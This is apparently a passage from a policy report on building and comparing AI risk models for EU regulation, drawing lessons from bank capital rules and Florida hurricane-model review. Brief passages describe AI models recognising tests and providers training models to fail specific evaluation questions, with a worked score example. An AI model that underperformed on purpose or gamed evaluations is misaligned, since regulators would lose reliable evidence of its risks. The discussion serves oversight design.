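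The committee has one project that comes closer to shared content, a technical report with a checklist for managing AI risks. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists the report as in development. A checklist could stop a provider from overlooking a hazard. It would not give a presumption of conformity if it contained only guidance, and a list of risks provides much less than a risk model with estimates.

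### Forty-one months to the first citation

The committee's record suggests that it could not keep up with changes in AI models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission makes its first request, with a deadline of 30 April 2025 |
| 30 April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025, which they also miss |
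| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC agree on measures to speed up the work |
| May 2026 | JTC 21's draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, is ready for enquiry |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes effect as a harmonised standard |

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the October 2025 measures, which aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote. Skipping the vote saves time but lowers quality somewhat, because the committee then deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next edition. A mistake that national bodies had pointed out could therefore still be published.

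EN 18286 is the first of the requested standards to complete the process. Digital Policy Alert records its adoption in *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The standard covers how a provider of high-risk systems organises its governance, its documentation and its control of a system over its life. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, the presumption of conformity extends to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The other standards were still in development in October. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that late standards were one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

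Providers release AI models much more often. Between the first request and its missed deadline 23 months later, Anthropic alone released Claude 2, Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly one every six months. At that pace, a company would release about seven models in the nearly 41 months between the first request and the first citation. An estimate of uplift that was accurate when the committee started work would be badly out of date by the time it had legal effect.

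This comparison is a little harsh, because the committee had to cover ten subjects for a new law. EN 18286 also moved faster towards the end, taking less than a year from the start of its enquiry to adoption. But the Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, so revised numbers would normally need another enquiry and assessment. Reform may not help enough, because the Commission proposal described in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* aims only to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four.

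### A standard for the format, another body for the contents

The slowness of standards committees matters much less for the parts of a risk model that seldom change. A standard could set the definitions that a shared baseline needs, the details that must accompany each parameter, and who reviews the estimates and when. Another body, most likely the AI Office, would publish the scenarios and numbers and revise them as evidence arrived.

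When prEN 18228 refers to another document without giving a date, the latest edition of that document applies. A standard could refer to a reference risk model in the same way, so that new estimates would take effect without a new standard. But whoever maintained the estimates could then change what providers must do to keep their presumption of conformity, with no enquiry and no new assessment. The Commission might well object, since its current request asks for references to be "clear and specific".

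A more modest standard would specify only how providers use the reference risk model. They would start from the current edition, record every value they changed and give their reasons. This would require more than the Code does. Providers could still challenge numbers they thought were wrong, and the maintaining body could use their reasons to see which of its estimates needed work.

JTC 21 could not supply any of this soon. If the Commission made a request in early 2027 and the committee took as long as it did with EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect in mid-2030. The AI Office does not have to wait, because its contractors are already writing a reporting template that providers could try out in their Model Reports. The committee could later standardise the parts that proved useful and drop the fields that every company answered in the same vague way.

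## Comparing results across providers

The reporting template that the AI Office's contractors are writing could show which assumptions each provider made. A regulator could then compare two providers' estimates and trace the difference to particular numbers.

### Two estimates of one threat

Providers A and B each estimate the annual harm from criminals who use the provider's AI model to extort money from small firms. An attack has three steps. The two AI models are equally capable, but the regulator doesn't know that.

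| | A | B | B with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Chance of completing step 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of completing step 2 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of completing step 3 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Successful attacks per year | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Harm per success | €5 million | €5 million | €5 million |
| Expected annual harm | €10 million | €2 million | €5 million |

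A's estimate is five times B's, partly because the two companies assumed different numbers of attempts. That number should be the same for both, because here it means the attempts criminals would make anyway. With 100 attempts in both calculations, B's estimate rises to €5 million and A's is only twice as large. The remaining difference arises because A assumes attackers complete the second step 40% of the time and B assumes 20%. A regulator that saw only the original totals might conclude that A's AI model was far more dangerous.

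The regulator can ask each company for its evidence on the second step, or have an outside evaluator test both AI models on it, instead of questioning both risk models in full. It can do this only if the companies report their risk models' parameters, and the Code does not require them to report all of them.

The regulator still can't tell whether 100 is right. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, A's estimate should be €100 million and B's €50 million. The numbers the companies agree on could also be wrong, perhaps because both took the 10% for the third step from the same security firm's report. A common value can also hide uncertainty. When one company assumed 40 attempts and the other 100, anyone comparing their reports could see that the number was uncertain. Once both use 100, the number is just as uncertain, but this is much harder to see. A body that supplies such a number should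 therefore also supply a range and ask for results at both ends.

The choice of the number of attempts matters most when there is a limit on acceptable risk, because whoever makes it partly decides which AI models can go on sale. Suppose the limit is €6 million a year. With 40 attempts, A's estimate is €4 million and B's is €2 million, so both AI models pass. With 100 attempts, only B's model passes, and with 1,000, neither does.

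### Differences in testing

Common inputs do not reduce differences in how companies test their own AI models. Since A's and B's models are equally capable, these differences could explain all of the remaining gap.

The companies may have used different tasks. If Company B's tasks were harder, its AI model would score lower without being any less useful to a criminal.

A and B may also have put different amounts of effort into their tests. A score depends on how many tries the model gets, which tools it can use and how much work the testers put into their prompts. A model that solves a task 20% of the time in a single try has a 49% chance of solving it at least once in three independent tries. If B allowed one try and A allowed several, that alone could explain the gap. A's figure would then probably be more realistic for a patient attacker, unless a failed attempt would alert the victim.

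Results could also be hard to compare if only some providers account for safeguards. Suppose that, without safeguards, attackers using either provider's model complete the second step 40% of the time, and that B's safeguards reduce this to 20%. If A reports the rate without safeguards and B reports the rate with them, both figures are accurate, but readers can't tell from them which product is safer, because A's safeguards might be better than B's.

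Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants worried that there is no standard template for making test results comparable across AI models and organisations. The participants thought better reporting standards would be a meaningful near-term improvement. A template would have to record at least the tasks, the number of tries, the tools and whether the safeguards were on.

The participants also worried about problems that a template would not solve, such as AI models recognising when they are being tested and companies gaming tests or reporting them selectively. Even identical procedures can be unfair, because prompts written for one AI model may draw weaker performance from another. A regulator might do better to ask each company for the highest score it can obtain, and have an outsider check that the company really tried.

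### Ranking and absolute risk

Some decisions need only a ranking, such as a company's choice of what to fix first or a regulator's choice of which of ten AI models to examine first. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different figures for annual damage and still agree on which safeguard helps most. Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release, however, requires an estimate of absolute risk, which Jackson and colleagues suggest may need to be a conservative upper bound.

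In the example of A and B, the number of attempts does not affect the ranking because there is only one scenario. A's estimate is twice B's whether criminals make 40 attempts or 1,000. With more than one scenario, the number of attempts can change the ranking. The estimates of €10 million and €5 million for 100 extortion attempts mean that each attempt causes expected harm of €100,000 with A's AI model and €50,000 with B's. If there is a second crime, fraud against pensioners, the expected harm per attempt might be €20,000 with A's model and €40,000 with B's. With 100 attempts at each crime, A's total is €12 million and B's is €9 million. With 100 attempts at extortion and 400 at fraud, A's total is €18 million and B's is €21 million, so B's model now looks more dangerous even though neither model has changed. A ranking across several scenarios is therefore reliable only if the shared inputs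 are roughly right relative to one another.

### How banks turn estimates into capital requirements

Banking regulators have compared banks' own risk estimates for nearly two decades. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money (its capital), so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital. Under Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, regulators sorted loans into broad classes and gave each class a fixed "risk weight". A bank multiplied each loan by its weight, added up the results to get its "risk-weighted assets", and needed capital worth 8% of the total. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so lending €100 to a company required €8 of capital.

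Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use either a standard formula much like the old one or, with their supervisor's approval, their own internal models. A bank with an internal model estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. Under the advanced version of the rules, it also estimates the share of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted. Multiplying these two numbers by the amount at stake gives the expected loss, which has the same structure as the sum for A and B.

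A formula in the rules turns the bank's estimates into a risk weight. For a company with a 0.38% chance of default, the weight is about 65%, so a €100 loan needs roughly €5.20 of capital instead of €8. A bank that estimates a lower risk therefore saves money, much as an AI provider that estimates a lower risk may avoid extra safeguards or a delayed release.

### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

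*Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), a report by the Basel Committee, the international body that writes these rules, describes a test of how consistent banks' internal models were. The Committee sent 32 large banks in 13 jurisdictions the same list of borrowers, including 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank reported the estimates it actually used, but only for borrowers to which it had some exposure. Because the borrowers were the same, differences in the estimates had to come almost entirely from the methods of the banks and their supervisors.

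The banks usually agreed on which of two borrowers was more likely to default, but they agreed much less about the level of risk. For many governments, even the middle half of the banks' estimates of the share of their money they would lose if the government defaulted spanned 25 to 35 percentage points.

Investors use the capital ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, to compare banks. To see how these differences affected it, the Committee calculated how a reported ratio of 10% would change if each bank used the median estimates instead of its own. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio stayed within one percentage point of 10%. For the rest, it moved by up to two points in either direction, so two banks that both reported 10% could be as far apart as 8% and 12% using the median estimates.

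Committee staff visited 12 of the banks and found ordinary explanations for some of the outliers. Some banks had applied data about medium-sized firms to very large ones. Others had too few defaults to work with and had adjusted their estimates by expert judgement. The Committee warned that an outlier is not necessarily wrong, since the benchmark was the median bank, which can also be wrong.

Internal models for trading showed similar differences. In January 2013, the Basel Committee (2013) reported that banks had produced substantially different results for the same portfolio of mostly simple investments. Its follow-up that December (Basel Committee, 2013) used more complex portfolios and again found significant variation.

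The AI Office could run a similar exercise by sending every provider the same scenario and the same test results for an unnamed AI model, and asking each to estimate the annual harm. Any differences between the estimates would come from the providers' risk models, not their AI models. The exercise would be cheap, and no provider would have to reveal its own test results.

### When a low estimate saves money

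Differences between banks can be accidental, but two studies suggest that some of them served the banks' interests. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied loans by German banks from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted internal models, but these were the largest and made about half of the loans.

The 45 banks could not switch all their loans at once, because supervisors had to approve the model for each portfolio. During the changeover, two of these banks might both have lent to the same company and estimated its chance of defaulting within a year. One bank's estimate determined how much capital it needed, while the other's had no effect on capital because its loan was still under the standard formula.

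The estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital requirements than where they did not. For loans under internal models, they were also below the actual default rate in every year of the study. Among the quarter of these loans that banks rated safest, the average predicted default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

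Bad luck is unlikely to explain the understatement, because the same banks' estimates were not too low for loans still under the standard formula. Banks with more to gain from understating risk, such as those with less capital, also understated it more. The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as less risky, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests they knew the real risk.

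Most of the understatement came from new loans. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to internal models, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their figures. Behn and colleagues discuss a fairly innocent explanation. If several banks compete for a customer, the bank with the most optimistic model can offer the best terms and will often win, so the loans on its books are the ones whose risk its model is most likely to have underestimated. They think the interest rates suggest the understatement was more deliberate, but the effect on banks' ability to absorb losses is the same either way.

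The models that supervisors approved first were somewhat better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. As in the Basel Committee's test, the error was in the estimated level of risk, not the ranking. A regulator that checked only whether an AI provider's risk model ranked the provider's products sensibly could miss the same kind of error.

Supervisors had examined and approved all of these models. Behn and colleagues suggest that the supervisors missed the bias partly because they reviewed one model at a time, and each review covered far fewer loans than the pooled data. This is a strong argument for having a regulator collect AI providers' estimates in a common format, because a bias that looks like a reasonable judgement in one company's report may be obvious when ten companies' reports are compared.

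When several banks lend jointly to one borrower, each reports its own estimate of the chance of default. In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. They used reports to American regulators from 15 very large banks, American and foreign-owned, on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Across a portfolio, estimates of the chance of default could differ by as much as one percentage point, when the average estimate was 2.5%. A difference of that size could change risk-weighted assets by a third for a typical loan. The pattern also held within the same bank over time, which suggests that it was not simply due to some banks being more optimistic than others. It was concentrated in loans to privately held companies, where outsiders have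 less information to check an estimate against. *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), the journal version of the study, reaches the same main conclusion.

Differences between providers' estimates don't always reflect bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks' estimates of the chance of default differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. The banks differed more systematically in how much they expected to lose after a default. Disagreement can also be informative. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, found that borrowers paid higher interest when their lenders disagreed more about the risk, even after accounting for how risky the loan was. If AI providers' estimates for a scenario are far apart, a regulator should likewise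 treat that scenario as less well understood, rather than just average the estimates.

The most worrying finding for AI is that estimates were lowest where a low estimate was most valuable. Banks save a little capital with every small reduction in estimated risk, but an AI provider close to a fixed limit has a stronger incentive. If the limit is €10 million and the provider's first estimate is €11 million, a few defensible changes to its assumptions would bring the estimate below the limit. Regulators should therefore examine estimates just under a limit most closely.

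### The output floor

Banking regulators responded by limiting how much capital a bank can save with internal models. Under the final version of Basel III, agreed in December 2017, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its internal models and again with the standard formulas. The "output floor" then works as follows:

*risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the internal-model result) and (72.5% of the standard result)*

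Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €60 billion by its internal models and €100 billion by the standard formulas. The floor is €72.5 billion, so the bank has to use that figure. At 8%, its required capital rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. If its internal models had given €80 billion, the floor would have made no difference. A bank can still benefit from a lower internal estimate of risk, but only down to 27.5% below the result of the standard formulas.

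The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each loan, so a bank can still understate one kind of risk if it is cautious about another. The floor also hides differences between results that fall below it, because two banks whose internal models give €50 billion and €70 billion will both report €72.5 billion.

Countries have been slow to adopt the floor. According to A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026), the new standards were due to start in January 2023, with the floor rising to its full level over five years. By May 2025, about 70% of the jurisdictions on the Basel Committee had introduced the standards or were about to. The UK has postponed its start to January 2027.

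The output floor will not take full effect in the EU until 2033. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, reports that risk-weighted assets would then be 8% higher on average. The EU is considering changes to the floor, and Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, finds that, of the options, making temporary relief permanent would reduce banks' requirements most by 2033.

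The largest US banks currently calculate their requirements using both standard rules and their own internal models, and must meet the stricter result, which amounts to a floor of 100%. In March 2026 regulators proposed to abolish the internal-model calculation and have these banks use a single set of more detailed standard rules, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that they would still allow some modelling of trading risks. Without internal models for ordinary loans, an output floor would have little effect. Wilkes (2026) writes in *Europe’s next chore* that the American rejection of the floor leaves the EU with difficult decisions.

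The American proposal would not make banks hold more capital, and Holland & Knight put the estimated reduction for the largest banks at up to 4.8%. A regulator can be strict or lenient whether it uses companies' models or its own formula.

A floor for AI could work the same way. If a reference risk model estimated the harm from B's AI model at €5 million, a 72.5% floor would stop B from using any figure below about €3.6 million, whatever its own risk model showed. But any error in the reference estimate would carry over to the floor.

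### What a standard formula misses

The main objection to standard formulas is that they ignore real differences in risk. The Basel Committee found that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights for loans came from real differences in what the banks owned. A rule that removed all of this variation would therefore remove mostly useful information.

Companies can also exploit what a formula ignores. Under Basel I, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, whether the company was sound or close to failure. Weaker companies paid more interest, so a bank could raise its profits by lending to them without needing more capital. Finer categories reduce this problem but do not remove it. Santos and two co-authors (2018) studied rules that set capital by credit rating and found that banks with less capital chose loans that were more exposed to a general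 downturn than other loans with the same rating.

A reference risk model for AI could have the same weakness. Suppose it assigned the same risk to every AI model that scored between 40% and 60% on a hacking test. A provider whose AI model scored 41% could then make it much better at hacking, up to a score of 60%, without changing its official risk. If the reference model ignored safeguards, a provider would get no credit for spending heavily on them and would have less reason to do so. Providers could also learn which tests mattered and train their AI models to do badly on those tests alone. Keeping the tests private would help with the last problem but not with the other two.

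Behn and colleagues expect that German banks would have understated risk less if supervisors had built the models, but they doubt the problem would have disappeared. They argue that once a rule is in place, companies change their behaviour to suit it, which makes the model less accurate whoever wrote it. They still think their findings support simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. That is a reasonable reading of the German evidence, though the study did not weigh the harm to safety from understated risk against any benefits of extra lending or better-directed credit.

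Using both a bank's own model and a standard formula helps because they fail in different ways. The bank's model can reflect details that no formula includes, but the bank has a reason to bias it in its own favor. The formula is harder to bias but easier to work around. If the two results differ widely, a supervisor knows that one of them needs explaining.

### Defaults and catastrophes

Banking differs from AI most in how much data it has. In 2008 alone, the German study covered more than 66,000 lending relationships, and 2% to 3% of borrowers defaulted each year. Anyone with access to the data could check within 12 months whether a bank's estimates had been too low. There are no comparable data on AI-enabled catastrophes, so providers' estimates can't be checked in the same way.

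Suppose one bank predicts that 1% of a group of 10,000 borrowers will default in a year and another predicts 2%. That is a difference between 100 and 200 defaults, so a single year will normally show which bank was closer. If two AI providers instead put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 2%, the chance of ten years without one is about 90% by the first estimate and 82% by the second. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do almost nothing to settle the disagreement, and by then both providers' AI models would be long out of use.

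In the Basel Committee's test, banks' risk weights varied most for governments, where defaults were rarest, and least for companies. The Committee thought that a lack of default data might be part of the reason. Government defaults are rare, but there have been enough to study. The risk of an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over an AI model is even harder to estimate, so AI providers would probably disagree more than the banks did.

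Banks also often lend to the same borrower, which allowed Plosser and Santos to compare the banks' risk estimates. AI providers normally assess only their own models, so their estimates can't be compared this way unless a regulator gives several providers the same case. AI providers also don't charge anything like an interest rate from which others could infer their private beliefs about the risk.

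The analogy is strongest for common cybercrimes, where a regulator could compare providers' estimates with recorded attacks. If it found that some providers consistently understated those risks, it would have good reason to be more sceptical of their estimates for catastrophes, which it cannot check.

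## Expertise, confidentiality and access

A regulator can compare providers' estimates to see where they disagree, but the providers may lack the evidence to settle the disagreement. Companies, governments and outside specialists each hold part of the knowledge needed for a risk model, and each has reasons to keep some of it secret.

### Who knows what

Suppose a risk modeller wants to estimate the annual harm from attackers who use one company's AI model to sabotage water utilities. The calculation might be:

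*expected annual harm = attempts per year × share using this AI model × share who get past its safeguards × chance of success with its help × harm per success*

Intelligence agencies and police know the most about how many attacks are attempted. The provider has the best data on who uses its AI model and how often its safeguards fail. The utilities' engineers understand the control systems an attacker would have to defeat, and public health specialists can best judge what contaminated water would do to a city.

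Good information about one factor is of little use if another is unknown. A provider might know that 10% of attackers use its AI model and that 5% of those get past the safeguards. If it can't tell whether there are 20 attempts a year or 2,000, its highest estimate of the harm will still be 100 times its lowest. An intelligence agency that knows there are 200 attempts will have an equally wide range of estimates if it can't tell whether the safeguards stop 50% of attackers or 99.5%.

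Some evidence can come only from the provider. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help with biological weapons, its experts mostly used an earlier version without the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would have hidden what it could do. Outsiders can't make such a version of a model whose weights are private. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give models with some safeguards switched off to CAISI, the American testing centre, according to DonanımHaber's *Google, Microsoft ve xAI, ABD hükümetine yapay zeka modellerine erken erişim imkanı*.

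The provider in turn needs specialists to interpret what its AI model produces. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten and gave doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often. Testers without that knowledge could mistake a confidently worded but unworkable plan for a dangerous one. Even specialists disagree. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable colleague's, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4.

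Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues pointed out that few people understand both AI and a particular type of harm, but a company can pair the two kinds of specialist. In one of Anthropic's exercises, five biologists each worked with an expert in using AI models, and each pair planned a defence against an engineered crop disease.

Governments can run tests that nobody else can. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the US government's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official gave a milder account in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), saying that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting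 it are separate steps in a risk model, with separate probabilities. Modellers who can't see the test results can't tell which account to use.

### What a nuclear agency could tell Anthropic

A company can't reliably recognise dangerous information about nuclear weapons without classified knowledge. Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, shows how some of that knowledge can reach a provider indirectly.

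In April 2024, NNSA staff began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give people information that could help them build a weapon. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier AI model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. The company used the list to build a classifier, which it had to check without showing the NNSA its users' conversations. So it generated hundreds of artificial conversations from examples the agency supplied, ran the classifier on them and sent the NNSA the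 results. The agency checked the classifier's labels, and the two sides repeated the process to improve it.

Anthropic reports that in preliminary tests the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons-related conversations, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test conversations were about weapons. In real use almost all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. The classifier did wrongly flag some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second system that reviewed flagged conversations together classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

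The main weakness of this arrangement is that the NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the examples and checked the results. If the agency had left out a route to a weapon, the tests would probably have missed it too, and Anthropic could not have noticed. The exchange also produced a safeguard without filling in a risk model, because a company can use the indicators to decide what to block, but not to estimate how many groups are seeking a weapon or how much an AI model would help them.

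An agency could also help with the risk model while revealing little. Suppose it secretly knows the chance that a certain step succeeds without AI. A provider could submit its AI model's test score, and the agency could answer only whether the model at least doubles that chance. The provider would then know whether it needed stronger safeguards. But the agency would have to limit the number of questions, because a provider could otherwise submit invented scores from 0 to 100 and find the exact score at which the answer changes in at most seven questions.

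Cooperation of this kind also depends on politics. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its AI models without restrictions. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology. The department does not appear to have published the outcome. But by June, Anthropic was working with US intelligence agencies on the tests of classified systems.

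The AI Office has no nuclear weapons experts to match the NNSA's and would need help from member states, of which only France has nuclear weapons. Providers can't make up for this by sharing what they learn from the American government, because the Code lets them redact their Model Reports where national security law requires it. The AI Office could therefore learn that a company uses a nuclear classifier but not what the classifier detects.

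### Three reasons for secrecy

Companies and governments keep parts of risk models secret for three main reasons, which call for different rules.

| Reason | Example | Who should not see it | When it can be published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | The skills of an unreleased AI model | Competitors | Often within months, once the AI model is on the market |
| Usefulness to attackers | The step at which most attempts to make a pathogen fail | Anyone without both clearance and a need to know | Perhaps never |
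| Test security | The questions in the AI Office's private evaluation tools | Providers | When new tests replace the old ones |

Commercial secrets need the least protection, because a leak mostly harms the company and the secrets usually lose their value quickly. A regulator can reasonably demand them in full and publish them after a delay or as part of an average.

Details that would help an attacker are different because a leak would harm the public, and publishing them later is often no safer. Even a regulator should limit how many of its own staff can see them. Delay does help with software flaws, which researchers can usually describe safely once users have installed a fix.

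Test questions can leak accidentally, for example if they end up in the data used to train a new AI model. The model's score can then be too high or too low. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a certain kind of task, and a test contains 100 such tasks. If the model has memorised the answers to 30, it will solve those 30 and 40% of the remaining 70, for a score of 58. If the provider instead trains it to fail those 30, it will score 28. Both scores would give the wrong probability on any curve that links test results to real attacks.

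Running a private test can reveal its questions to the provider, because evaluators usually send them to an AI model on the provider's servers. Measure 3.5 of the Code addresses part of this problem. When a provider gives independent evaluators access to a released AI model, it must not train on their questions or the model's answers without their permission.

A company can also give a false reason for secrecy. It might remove the failure rate of its safeguards from a public report "for security" when the number is actually just embarrassing. If companies had to mark each redaction with its reason, the AI Office could check the redactions against the full text and order the company to restore anything it had removed without a valid reason.

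### What EU law protects and what companies must publish

Article 78 of the AI Act restricts what the AI Office can do with the information it obtains. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests, among other things. The wording is broad enough to include the contractors who build reference risk models. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once it has served the purpose for which they obtained it.

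Article 78 governs how authorities handle confidential information and does not entitle a provider to withhold it from them. A provider therefore can't refuse to give the AI Office its risk model's parameters merely because they are trade secrets.

The deletion rule suits a single inspection better than a reference risk model, which needs records from many years. The AI Office could reduce this problem by stating, when it requests data, that it will also use the data to maintain the risk model. It would still have to avoid revealing one company's secrets to another. If a published estimate changed sharply just after one provider submitted its results, competitors could guess what those results were.

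The public receives much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, a provider publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The provider may remove anything that would make its safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information, and need not publish a summary for an AI model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer than a reference model. A provider can therefore comply without publishing any scenarios or parameters, so outside researchers who want to check its assumptions depend on what it chooses to disclose.

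### Tiered disclosure

An organization can show different parts of a risk model to different people instead of publishing all of it or keeping it all secret. The workshop's participants supported sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Each body's access would depend on its security clearance and legal mandate. The participants compared this to disclosing software flaws, where a warning helps defenders prepare but too much detail helps attackers.

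Although they thought structure was often more useful to share than parameter values, the participants also wanted to restrict some structural details, and the right dividing line depends on the type of harm. The arrangement might look like this for two scenarios:

| Part of the risk model | Ransomware against hospitals | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Public | Broad outline public, detailed steps for cleared bodies |
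| Parameters without AI | Public, with sources | Ranges for vetted staff at providers, exact values for cleared bodies |
| Uplift and safeguards | AI Office, with rounded figures for the public | AI Office staff with clearance, with a general conclusion for the public |
| Test questions | AI Office and its evaluators | AI Office and its evaluators |

Ranges and rounded figures let outsiders see roughly how a result was calculated. If the public version gives a safeguard's failure rate as "1% to 5%", a researcher can calculate that the true risk could be up to five times as high as an estimate based on 1%. The researcher couldn't do this if the public version only described the failure rate with a word such as "low".

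Evaluators' access to AI models can also come in levels. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a range from "black-box" access, in which evaluators send questions and read the answers, to "white-box" access, which includes the model's weights. The report, which Google supported, finds that developers restrict access because they fear theft and leaks, while evaluators lack the information to do their work well. It proposes matching security controls to each kind of access and giving evaluators only what they need, for a limited time. It covers private evaluators and not government regulators, but the same approach could help the AI Office. For instance, measuring how much an AI model helps novices generally requires only black-box access to a version without refusals, and not access to the weights, whose theft would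 do the most damage.

### Protecting people who report problems

Rules about who may see a risk model are of little use if companies avoid writing down what they find. Suppose a provider discovers that its AI model can help with a step in an attack, and has no fix yet. It expects a fine of €10 million if it tells the regulator. Saying nothing is cheaper, because a 10% chance that the regulator will find out and fine it €40 million has an expected cost of €4 million. If early disclosure cut the fine to €1 million, reporting would be cheaper.

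The workshop's participants suggested "safe harbour" protection for companies, evaluators and government bodies that disclose a risk scenario in good faith before a safeguard is in place. The AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, so a safe harbour would be most useful for near misses and for scenarios that have not yet caused harm. It should cover only the disclosure, so that a company that reports a problem and then leaves it unfixed is still held responsible.

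Measure 3.5 of the Code also contains a narrower protection. Providers that give independent evaluators access to a model must not retaliate against them for testing it or publishing the findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. This protection doesn't cover companies that disclose information to the regulator.

Participants also wanted a trusted third party, independent of both government and industry, to receive sensitive information. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by the American space agency NASA, which collects reports of mistakes from pilots and others and removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days, though crimes and accidents are excluded. Anonymity would be harder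 to preserve in AI, because a report about the most capable model on the market would identify its provider even without a name, whereas thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake. An AI version would therefore have to rely more on legal protection than on anonymity.

### Florida's hurricane models

Florida has used a form of tiered disclosure for risk models since the 1990s. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, the industry increasingly turned to computer models that simulate thousands of possible storms and estimate the damage. Private firms build most of these models and regard their workings as trade secrets, although the results help determine what homeowners pay for insurance. In 1995 the state created a panel of experts, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, to review the models. Insurers that base their rates on a hurricane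 model must use one the commission has accepted.

A modelling firm submits a public document that describes its methods and gives results for standard cases, such as the expected annual loss per $1,000 of insured property in each postcode. A team that includes a meteorologist, an engineer, a statistician, an actuary and a computer scientist then visits the firm to examine the details. Florida law exempts trade secrets from the state's strict rules on open records and meetings, so the firm can also explain those secrets to the commission in a closed session.

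A team led by Florida International University develops a public model with state funding, and the insurance regulator uses it to check the rates that insurers propose. The public model goes through the same review as the private ones, and insurers must supply data on their policies and losses when the regulator or the university asks. Without that requirement, the public team would have had much less evidence than its private competitors.

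An AI provider could similarly publish its estimates for a few standard scenarios and let inspectors examine the rest on its premises. The inspectors could compare the estimates with a public reference risk model, and building that model would show them which assumptions matter most.

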